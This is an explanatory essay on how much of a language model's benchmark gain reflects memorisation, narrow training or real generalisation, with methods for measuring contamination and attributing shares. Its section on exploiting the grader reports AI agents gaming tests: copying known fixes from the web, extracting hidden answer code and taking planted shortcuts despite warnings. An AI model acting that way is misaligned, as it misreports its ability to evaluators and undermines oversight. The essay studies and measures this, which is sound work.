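# How much of a language model's benchmark gain is memorisation, narrow training or real generalisation

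## What a higher benchmark score can consist of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are mostly written questions. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that chief executives quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders. A score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. If an older model scores 60% on a benchmark and its successor scores 75%, the benchmark gain is 15 percentage points.

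When a new model scores 15 points higher on a benchmark, its developer presents the gain as evidence that the model is more capable, and often it is. The same gain can also occur because the training data contained the questions or very similar ones, or because the developer trained the model heavily on that one kind of question. The score alone does not show which explanation is right, and each implies quite different performance on other tasks.

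### How training and testing came to overlap

A developer trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, which uses by far the most text, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers so that it produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, as with sums or computer code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

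Real pipelines have more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models whose training data is public. The models go through pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation, which has the same last three phases, ending with RLVR.

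Test questions can get into the training data at any stage, and the stage probably matters. A question on one web page is a single document among billions in pretraining, but a model may attempt a question in its reinforcement learning data repeatedly and be rewarded for each right answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

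Machine learning has long had a rule against training on the test set. In Hardt's summary, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The test set represents all the problems that were not in the training data, so it must be kept out of that data too. Similarly, if a teacher hands out the exam a week early, high marks reveal little about how well the class knows the rest of the syllabus.

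Statisticians would have kept the test set secret, but machine learning researchers put theirs online for anyone to download. For a long time this did less harm than one would expect, because each model trained on a known dataset. During the 2010s, the ranking of image classifiers on one benchmark carried over well to others, but their scores did not, even between similar datasets. This is a reason for caution when interpreting the exact size of a gain. Language models, however, train on crawls of the same internet where the tests are published, and outsiders evaluating a model neither know nor control what was in the crawl.

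Overlap between benchmarks and training text is easy to find when the text is public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for exact phrases in very large bodies of text, checked 24 widely used benchmarks against three major corpora and found non-trivial contamination in 12. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can run such a check. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and concluded that the developers of only 9 had published enough for others to judge the overlap. A model's outputs sometimes reveal it. SWE-bench Verified tests models on repairing faults in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reported that every frontier model the company had tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original human-written fix or exact details of the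 problem statement.

Developers filter their data, mainly by deleting passages that share long strings of words with known tests. Writing new questions also helps, but less than one would expect. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has new problems every year. Leech reported in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a 2025 funding proposal, that at least 3 of 15 problems in the 2025 contest already had close variants online when it was held. By December, when he opened the prediction market *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025) on Manifold, he had counted at least 7 of 30.

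### Four parts of a gain

An imaginary school mathematics benchmark includes the question, "A coat costs £84 after a 30% discount. What did it cost before?" The old model got it wrong, and the new one correctly answers £120.

The new model's training data may have contained that very question and its answer. The model can then produce "£120" without any working, but it loses this advantage if an examiner changes the discount to 40%, which makes the answer £140. Memorisation is the part of a gain that exists only on test items the model saw in training, word for word or nearly so. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "exact duplicate" for a training item that contains a test item verbatim, apart from formatting.

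Suppose instead that the training data contained this question: "A town lost 20% of its inhabitants and now has 36,000. How many did it have before?" It shares hardly any wording with the test question, but a model that has learned to solve it (divide by the fraction that remains) can solve the test question too. Near-duplicate matching is the part of a gain that comes from training on items equivalent in content to test items but worded differently. Such an item is called a semantic duplicate, and it qualifies if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A more general problem with the same method therefore also qualifies. Semantic duplicates occur outside mathematics too. Leech's example is "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" and a request to name the artist of the portrait known as La Gioconda. Soft contamination is the presence of semantic duplicates in training data. Filters that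 compare strings of words mostly miss it, but searches by meaning find a good deal of it.

A third possibility is that the developer generates fifty thousand percentage problems, on mark-ups, interest, mixtures and tax, and runs RLVR on them until the model rarely makes a mistake. The model can then solve the coat question and new percentage questions, which is a real skill, but it gets no better at geometry. Narrow training gain is the part of a score increase that comes from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning aimed at one kind of task and does not carry over to other kinds.

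Practice and near-duplicate matching overlap. Among fifty thousand percentage problems, some will ask for the price before a discount, and these are semantic duplicates of the coat question. The fewer basic types of problem a subject has, the greater the overlap. In his review of the year, *AI in 2025*, Leech calls competition mathematics "surprisingly low-dimensional", meaning that a modest number of patterns covers most of it. Anyone who splits a gain into parts has to decide how broadly to define "equivalent", and a different definition will move points from one part to another.

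A different kind of problem is to determine whether a price can return exactly to its starting value after a series of changes, each either a 30% rise or a 30% cut. It cannot, because a rise multiplies the price by 13/10 and a cut by 7/10, so a return would require a product of 13s and 7s, which is odd, to equal a power of 10, which is even. Practising discount problems doesn't teach a procedure for this. If training has improved the model in a way that lets it find such an argument without having seen a similar one, and the same improvement lets it answer the coat question, then the gain on the coat question is deep generalisation, meaning the part that carries over to problems unlike those in the training data.

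Whether a problem is "unlike" the training data depends on what the data contains, and someone has very probably posted the shopkeeper puzzle somewhere. *Position* (2025), which recommends AI competitions as the standard for evaluation, defines generalisation as good performance on tasks entirely novel to the model, which is as strict as this last part requires. Under that definition, fresh examples from a familiar source do not count.

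### A ladder of transfer

The answer "£120" looks the same whether it came from memorisation, narrow training or real generalisation. To tell these apart, an evaluator can check where else scores rose, starting with questions similar to the training data and moving to less similar ones.

The first level is seen items, which have a copy or an equivalent in the training data. The second is held-out items, which belong to the same benchmark but have no copy or equivalent in the training data. The third is control benchmarks, which are separate tests of the same skill, such as another publisher's arithmetic test for the coat question. The highest level is unfamiliar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for a gain that reaches held-out items but not control benchmarks.

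| Part of the gain | Seen items | Held-out items | Control benchmarks | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Near-duplicate matching | Yes | Often | Seldom | No |
| Narrow training gain | Yes | Yes | If they set the same kind of task | No |
| Deep generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "often" in the second row is the least intuitive entry, because it means that training on reworded equivalents of some test items can also help with other items. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but barely changed on a related detective-story test. The detective-story result is weak evidence that the gain doesn't transfer, because the model was near chance on that test to begin with. Training on verbatim copies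 of half the items had much the same effect as training on equivalents. The gain that copies produce on the other half is not memorisation under the definition above, because it is not confined to the items the model saw.

These tests rule out explanations in order, starting with memorisation. A gain on held-out items cannot come from memorisation, but it can come from any of the other three sources. A gain on a control benchmark can come from either narrow practice or a more general improvement. Several sources can also contribute to a gain on the same item, so an evaluator must decide the order in which to assign the points before the shares can add up to 100%.

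### Leech's guess

Gavin Leech of the research firm Arb Research, who also co-wrote the soft contamination study, proposed this division in *AI in 2025*, published in December 2025. He described apparent progress as "an unknown mixture" of four things: a real increase in general capability, an increase in hidden contamination, "benchmaxxing" and "usemaxxing". He defines benchmaxxing as mastering a small set of static examples instead of generalising, and usemaxxing as using reinforcement learning to master a small set of narrow tasks instead of learning something deeper. He thought it reasonable to attribute 25% of the apparent progress to each, "with low confidence".

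Leech's "general capability" corresponds to deep generalisation, and his "usemaxxing" to narrow training gain. Hidden contamination is mainly near-duplicate matching, because filters miss equivalent items, but it also includes undetected verbatim copies. Benchmaxxing spans memorisation, near-duplicate matching and narrow training gain, because a developer can fit a model to a particular test by using the test items, rewritten versions of them or heavy practice in the test's format. Leech's four quarters therefore don't match the four parts defined here one to one. The most we can take from his figures is that deep generalisation accounts for 25% of the gain and the other three parts share the remaining 75%.

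A later version of the review adds human cheating as a fifth ingredient and assigns 20% to each, with a small but growing contribution from cheating by AI. The review does not define human cheating. Deliberate training on test items would count as memorisation here, because the four parts depend on what the model learned, not on anyone's intentions. Selective reporting of results would be a fault in the measurement, not part of the model's gain.

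These shares are guesses with no measurement behind them, and Leech labels the whole review as subjective impressions. In the revision, general capability fell from 25% to 20% only because the list got longer. In the Manifold market, also in December 2025, he put hidden interpolation over semantic duplicates alone at 35%. That figure is for the rise between 2023 and 2026 in a composite index of many benchmarks, so it does not strictly contradict the 25%, but the difference suggests how imprecise both are. By mid-2026 Arb Research was still seeking money on Manifund, a site for funding research projects, to separate generalisation from memorisation. Leech's sentence is useful for its list of ingredients, which an evaluator can try to measure.

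### Who needs the split

Forecasters have the most direct need to know how much of a benchmark gain is real generalisation. Leech argues that if models generalise less than their scores suggest, we should expect slower progress on work that is unlike the training data. For people who forecast AI, the most important example of such work is research.

The best choice of model depends on the job. Hardt asks whether one would rather have the worse student who prepared more for the exam or the better student who prepared less. A firm that needs percentages worked out all day can be happy with the first. Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously the objection that developers may reasonably aim to bring every common task into the training data, and that usefulness may not require deep generalisation. They reply that developers should then say that this is their aim, and that even very good interpolation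 between known examples may fall short on new problems. They also warn against reading their results as proof that the gains are illusory, since they consider them confounded.

Misjudging a benchmark gain matters more when the score informs a company's safety decisions. The company will tighten its safeguards too early if it mistakes memorised answers for ability, or too late if it dismisses a real gain as contamination. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could straightforwardly rule out ASL-4, a higher level in its safety rules. According to a statement quoted in *AI in 2025*, the decision also drew on a survey of Anthropic's staff. OpenAI considers tracking autonomous software engineering an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, and SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure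 of that ability until OpenAI stopped using it.

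## Defining the gain and the shares before measuring

A score on SWE-bench Verified depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program that gives the model tools and prompts and lets it retry. Among models with public results in at least two scaffolds, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, so changing the scaffold alone could produce a 15-point gain. Scores also varied between submissions that named the same model and scaffold. One company submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its own agent three times, and the number of tasks solved ranged from 198 to 314 out of 500.

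A published score can rise without any change in what the model learned if the model gets more computation at test time or a better scaffold, if people report results selectively, or if the model exploits the grader. An evaluator has to remove these effects before dividing the remaining gain into memorisation, narrow training and real generalisation.

### Holding the test fixed

Computation and scaffolds are the easier pair to control. The evaluator gives both models the same items, prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and thinking budget (the number of tokens a model may use before it has to finish). This usually means running the older model again, because public results rarely come from matching setups. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) examined 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. Using ten models and ten scaffolds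 that did appear in more than one combination, Bulut attributed 81% of the variance in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. Because the sample was so small, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anything from 2% to 39%.

The thinking budget affects scores on some benchmarks much more than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same scaffold for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, though they used only 12 of its problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and five million tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, another software engineering test,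 nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Letting a model submit more than one answer, and counting any correct one, added between 6 and 17 points depending on the benchmark.

The budget can change the gain as well as the two scores. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who picks a single budget therefore partly determines the gap between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. The gain then includes any improvement from training the new model to make better use of a long budget, but not the effect of giving extra tokens only to the new model.

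### Selective reporting

A developer can test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Every score is partly luck, so the best of many will tend to be too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In the simulation, a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one by entering more variants.

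The documented case is Meta's Llama 4. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, recount that before one release Meta tested 27 variants on a platform of this kind and then released the best. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

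There is no standard deduction for this, because outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. Similar variants get mostly the same questions right, so 27 of them inflate the best score less than 27 independent tries would. Yang and Chen estimate that they are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on the similarity assumed. They calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive, rather than correcting the score.

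An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by running the released model on every benchmark and ignoring the developer's figures. All the scores then come from the same model, and none depends on a lucky run by the developer. But if the developer chose a variant that happened to suit the benchmark's questions, its scores will still be inflated, and only testing on new questions will show this. The effect is easy to mistake for memorisation, because in both cases the advantage disappears on new questions.

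### Exploiting the grader

A model that can run commands and open files sometimes gets the answer, or the score, without solving the task. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested for this on SWE-bench Multilingual. The benchmark consists of real software bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the fixes are on the web. In Cursor's copies, they were sometimes also in the project's version history. Cursor ran the same models in its usual harness and then in a sealed one, where it had deleted the history and blocked web access except for downloading software packages.

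Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness (91.2% against 76.3%) and about 6 points higher in the sealed one, with both models at maximum effort. Roughly 60% of the apparent gain therefore depended on access to the web and the history. Some of that access may have been legitimate, such as reading documentation, so copying alone probably accounts for less than 60%. Still, Cursor audited the same model's runs on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix.

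Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The second score can come from a paired rerun, an ablation (a run with the shortcut removed) or a defensible honest baseline. Cursor obtained its second score with a sealed harness.

Without that second score, the result depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding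 them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks.

Telling the model not to cheat has little effect. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted an optional shortcut in each of three data-modelling tasks. Seven agents took the shortcut in 60% of runs, and in 54% when the instructions warned against such shortcuts. Isolating the grader looks more promising, although the evidence comes from different tasks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark whose grader uses its own clean copy of the code, found exploit attempts in 1.3% of 2,912 trials. Setting the scores of the successful attempts to zero lowered each model's average by at most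 0.13 points.

### A share as a counterfactual

Apart from sampling error, the remaining gain comes from training. Comparing the new model's score with the score it would have had without one ingredient gives that ingredient's share.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies this definition to single training examples. It uses many models, each trained on a random subset of the data. For each example, it compares the performance of models that trained on it with the performance of models that did not. For a finished commercial model, we have only one side of this comparison. As *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out, we can observe how a model performs on an example it trained on, but not how the same model would have performed without that training example.

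Some notation helps here. Let N be the set of all the ways in which the new model's training differs from the old model's: more exact duplicates of test items, more semantic duplicates, more practice on that kind of task, and everything else, such as a larger network or better general data. For any subset A of these changes, let v(A) be the expected score of a model whose training included the changes in A and otherwise followed the old recipe. With no changes we have the old model, whose score is v(∅), and with all of them we have the new one, so:

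gain = v(N) − v(∅)

The effect of removing ingredient i from the new model is:

v(N) − v(N without i)

"Absent" here means the new model had no more of the ingredient than the old one. If both models trained on the same leaked questions, the leak may have raised both scores by ten points and added nothing to the gain. The evaluator must also decide what should replace the removed data. If nothing does, the model also trains for less time, and the comparison mixes the effect of losing that data with the effect of shorter training. The same amount of unrelated text is a reasonable substitute.

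The ingredients don't correspond exactly to the four parts of a gain. For example, reinforcement learning on percentage problems might also help a model solve quite different problems. The points gained on those other problems would disappear if the developer removed the training, but they count as deep generalisation because the improvement carried over. An evaluator therefore needs to know both what an ingredient contributed and on which kinds of item.

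### When two ingredients teach the same thing

Suppose a model would score 40 with neither duplicates nor reinforcement learning, 55 with either alone, and 60 with both. The total gain is 20 points. Adding the duplicates first raises the score by 15 points, but adding them after the reinforcement learning raises it by only 5, because the model can already solve many of the questions they would have helped with.

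| Order of adding | Duplicates earn | Reinforcement learning earns |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates first | 15 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning first | 5 | 15 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |

The effects of removing each ingredient also don't add up to the total gain. Removing either of the two ingredients from the finished model lowers its score by 5 points, which accounts for only 10 of the 20 points gained. Adding either one alone to the starting model raises its score by 15 points, so the two separate gains add up to 30.

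The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, is the average in the last row. For each possible order of adding the ingredients, record how much the score rises when ingredient i joins those already present. Then average over all the orders:

share of i = average of [v(earlier ingredients plus i) − v(earlier ingredients)]

Shares calculated this way always add up to the gain. An ingredient that never affects the score gets a share of zero, and two ingredients with identical effects get equal shares.

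Cleaning the data would have lowered the score by 5 points, not the 10 that the Shapley value assigns to duplicates. The other 5 are half of the ten overlapping points, which either ingredient could have supplied and which the Shapley value divides equally by convention. The 10 points therefore don't show that half of what the model learned came from duplicates.

The shares also depend on how finely we divide the ingredients. Suppose the duplicates consist of verbatim copies and reworded equivalents, and either kind alone would have the duplicates' full effect. If we count them separately, reinforcement learning joins first in only a third of the orders, and its average contribution falls from 10 points to 8.3, even though the model hasn't changed. This matters for any split that counts exact and semantic duplicates separately, including the split into four parts.

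Other conventions are possible. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in medical test scores between models and harnesses, and counts the interaction between the two as part of the harness's share. That is sensible for estimating how much the choice of harness could matter, but it would be a poor way to rate the models. For a benchmark gain, reporting only "10 points" would mislead a buyer. The range from 5 to 15 is more informative, because the score would fall by 5 points if the duplicates were removed, and the duplicates could have raised it by 15 on their own.

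Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of compute, since each v(A) requires a separately trained model. Four ingredients have 16 combinations, and the old and new models supply only two of them. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which divides credit among the languages in a training mix, would need 2^K − 1 models to get exact values for K languages, so it estimates each language's contribution during a single training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) follows the approach of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). It fits an equation to the results of about 230 existing models and calculates Shapley values from the equation's predictions. This takes far less compute, but the accuracy of the shares depends on the accuracy of the equation.

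### Percentage points and logits

A rise from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth of a model's errors, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds, though both are gains of 10 points. Near the top of the scale, the model has few wrong answers left to correct, so even a large improvement can add only a few points. The ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Across the 166 runs that Bulut analysed, 27 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were never solved. If those tasks are faulty or impossible, the highest attainable score is 94.6%.

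On the logit scale, a gain of 10 percentage points is larger near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For a proportion p of correct answers, the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A rise from 45% to 55% is 0.40 logits, while a rise from 85% to 95% is 1.21.

The choice between points and logits can change how much two ingredients appear to overlap. Suppose the score is 80 with neither, 90 with either one and 95 with both. In points, the second ingredient adds half as much as the first. In logits, the first adds 0.81 and the second 0.75, so most of the apparent overlap comes from the ceiling. In the earlier example, with scores of 40, 55 and 60, the second ingredient adds about a third as much as the first on either scale, so the ceiling doesn't explain that overlap.

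Bulut's data allow a partial test of the two scales. In 36 runs, the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other runs, but never together. Adding their effects in percentage points missed the actual score by 13.7 points on average, while a statistical model that added them in logits missed by 7.4. The scale may explain only part of this difference, because the logit model also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Averaging the same model's other runs did just as well, with an error of 7.2 points. Where only the model or only the scaffold had appeared in other runs, adding in percentage points was more accurate than the logit model.

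Logits can give too much weight to small gains near the ceiling. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer takes a model from 98% to 99%, a gain of 0.70 logits, which is about the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. It seems best to report the gain and its shares in percentage points, then recalculate the shares in logits. If the shares change much, they depend on the scale.

### Choosing the baseline

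The shares also depend on which older model the evaluator compares against. Ho and colleagues divided a 2018 language model's improvement over earlier models among larger networks, more data and better algorithms. More data accounted for 26% of the improvement over a 2012 model but none of the improvement over a 2016 model.

The previous model is the natural baseline for someone deciding whether to upgrade, or for a forecaster estimating how fast models are improving. It is also the hardest baseline to analyse, because the developer may have changed the data, the network and the training methods at once.

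Comparing a model with itself before post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) measures only what post-training added. Both versions share the same pretraining data, so the effect of any test items in it largely cancels out. It may not cancel completely, because post-training could make it easier for the model to produce an answer it had already stored. Some of the gain may also come from learning to follow instructions and answer in the required format.

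An equal-compute baseline is an older model trained with the same amount of calculation as the new one. Comparing the two shows whether the newer recipe gets more out of that calculation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) makes this comparison with a regression across 56 models. Ho and colleagues express a new method's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's compute would have to grow to match it. They estimate a factor of 7.2 for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. However, equal compute is the wrong baseline for measuring total progress, because the measured gain excludes any general ability that came from a larger training run.

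## Testing for memorised test items

Memorisation can raise a score only if the model saw test items in training and still uses them. Developers can check whether it saw them by searching their training data. People who have a model's weights but not its data can measure the probability the model assigns to a test item, and everyone else has to infer this from its answers.

### Searching the training data

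Most searches look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. A program lists every test item that shares a long enough sequence with a training document. If n is eight, the question "A coat costs £84 after a 30% discount. What did it cost before?" contains six such sequences. If a web page has the same question about a jacket, four of the six still match. If the page has 40% instead of 30%, none match, because all six include that figure. The search therefore finds reposted questions but misses most semantic duplicates.

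Some matches are false positives. A reading-comprehension question usually quotes a passage from a public source, and the corpus may contain the passage without the question or the answer.

A list of matches doesn't show how much the overlap raised a model's score. OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3 used matches to sort benchmark questions into "clean" and "dirty", and many developers have since done the same to compare scores on the two groups. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, report that Llama 3's developers estimated a possible gain of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. These estimates are unreliable because dirty questions may also be easier. Text repeated on many websites tends to be about well-known things,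 which a model would probably get right anyway.

Outsiders can search the web instead, as Reddy and Karmakar did in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). They looked up 513 MMLU questions and flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, which is direct evidence of what is on the web but only indirect evidence of what any model trained on. They also report an "estimated performance gain" of 4 points, but they calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a constant of 0.4, so it would be positive even for a model that had memorised nothing.

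### Measuring how probable the model finds the text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text usually raises the probability of that text. A membership-inference test uses this to judge whether a text was in the training data. The evaluator feeds in a test item and calculates, for instance, its average log-probability per character:

score = (1/c) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)

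where c is the number of characters. A score well above those of similar texts that the model cannot have seen suggests that the item was in the training data. False positives arise when the item is simply predictable, or when the comparison texts differ in topic or date. False negatives arise when the model saw the item only once or twice, or when later training changed its probabilities.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, calculated this score for GSM8k, a benchmark of primary-school word problems with 1,319 test items. They compared it with each model's drop in performance on newly written problems. Models that gave the GSM8k text a higher probability tended to have a larger drop, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22b gave the text the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version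 gave it the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a very small number of GSM8k problems, gave the text a high probability and had hardly any drop. A Mistral model that gave the text a fairly low probability had one of the largest drops. Its developers had trained it using a reward model (a second model that grades reasoning steps), and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about GSM8k's solutions but not the problems themselves.

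Researchers disagree about how sensitive such tests can be. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data containing known numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. According to a trend they fitted, a single copy was enough for almost all the models to predict the test text better than any amount of training on the clean corpus would have allowed. They note that this may contradict earlier findings that membership inference works poorly on pretrained models. The findings may be compatible, because an effect too faint to detect on one problem can be clear when averaged over 5,000. The models' scores stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies, so a positive likelihood test does not imply a higher benchmark score.

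### Asking the model to complete an item

In a completion test, the evaluator hides part of an item and asks the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar hid either one of the wrong answer options or one long word of the question. On average, the six models they tested restored the hidden option verbatim 14% of the time and the hidden word 47% of the time. When Reddy and Karmakar counted an option as restored if half its words matched, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

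That figure is very probably too high. It is based on an almost zero chance of guessing a missing word, as if the model were picking from the whole vocabulary, but anyone who knows the subject can fill many such blanks from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options can be predictable too. If the visible ones are 10, 20 and 40, 30 is a fair guess. Verbatim recall of a long, unusual wrong option is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

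Completion tests also produce false negatives. A model may have learned which answer goes with a question without being able to recite the question, and the grading program may score its output incorrectly. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never restored a word or an option exactly, but it partially matched 77% of the options. It also answered only 29% of ordinary four-option questions correctly, which is close to chance. Both results look more like grading errors than evidence of what the model had memorised.

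### Rewording and renumbering

An evaluator can also change an item without changing the skill it requires, and see whether the score falls. Reddy and Karmakar found that average accuracy on 100 MMLU questions fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when GPT-4o reworded them. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 9 points. Its own wording may have been easier for it, and with so few questions some of the change is luck. Rewording can clarify a question or garble it, so a fall does not always indicate memorisation.

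In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, rewording the instructions or renaming the variables more heavily at each step. They defined a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in score between two consecutive steps. StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that was in its training data. However, its sensitivity did not stand out on CodeContest, which was also in its training data, so the test can miss a benchmark that a model was trained on. High sensitivity also does not prove memorisation, because a model that barely understands a problem may also fail when the wording changes.

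Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on Defects4J (between 0.2 and 0.4) and CVEFixes (below 0.1), two benchmarks that programmers had long suspected of leaking. Djiré and colleagues interpret this as a sign of generalisation, but they concede that a model that has seen an item very many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it. Low sensitivity would then conceal heavy memorisation.

Changing the numbers is a stricter test, because a stored answer becomes wrong. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and new numbers. They ran 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Some of the results were:

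| Model | Original 100 questions | Average over 50 new sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemma2-9b | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 |

Changing only the names made little difference on average, but changing the numbers lowered most scores. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would harder arithmetic, and the new versions have more three-digit answers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

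Mirzadeh and colleagues called most of the drops in score statistically significant, using a test that treats the original score as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the original score also comes from a limited sample. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

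The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations each model's original score is above its average on the 50 sets. If the original wording gave a model no advantage, its original score should fall within the usual spread of its scores on those sets. Gemma2-9b's score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average and Phi-2's is 3.3 above, which is hard to attribute to chance. o1-preview's is 1.8 above, and GPT-4o's shows no difference.

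For the best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65 points, and o1-preview's fell to 77%. This shows how easily those models were distracted, but it is poor evidence of memorisation, because the added remark makes the problem harder even for a model that was never trained on the original.

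### Fresh items of equal difficulty

Newly written items avoid the problem of tolerance to small changes, because they have no memorised original nearby. The evaluator gives both models the public benchmark and a fresh set of the same kind, and calculates:

memorised part of the gain ≈ gain on public items − gain on fresh items

Suppose the old model scores 60% on the public items and 57% on the fresh ones, and the new model scores 75% and 68%. The gain is 15 points on the public items and 11 on the fresh ones, which leaves 4 points for memorisation.

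The new model's gap of 7 points would have been a worse estimate. The old model also scored 3 points lower on the fresh items, perhaps because they were slightly harder. Subtracting the old model's gap corrects for this extra difficulty only if it lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If a fifth of the fresh items were too hard for both models, a general improvement worth 15 points on the public set would add only 12 on the fresh set, and an evaluator would wrongly attribute the 3-point difference to memorisation.

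Even if the items were perfectly matched, memorisation might not account for all 4 points. Training on a reworded version of a public item can help a model answer that item but none of the fresh ones. A developer may also have released the model variant that happened to score highest on the public set.

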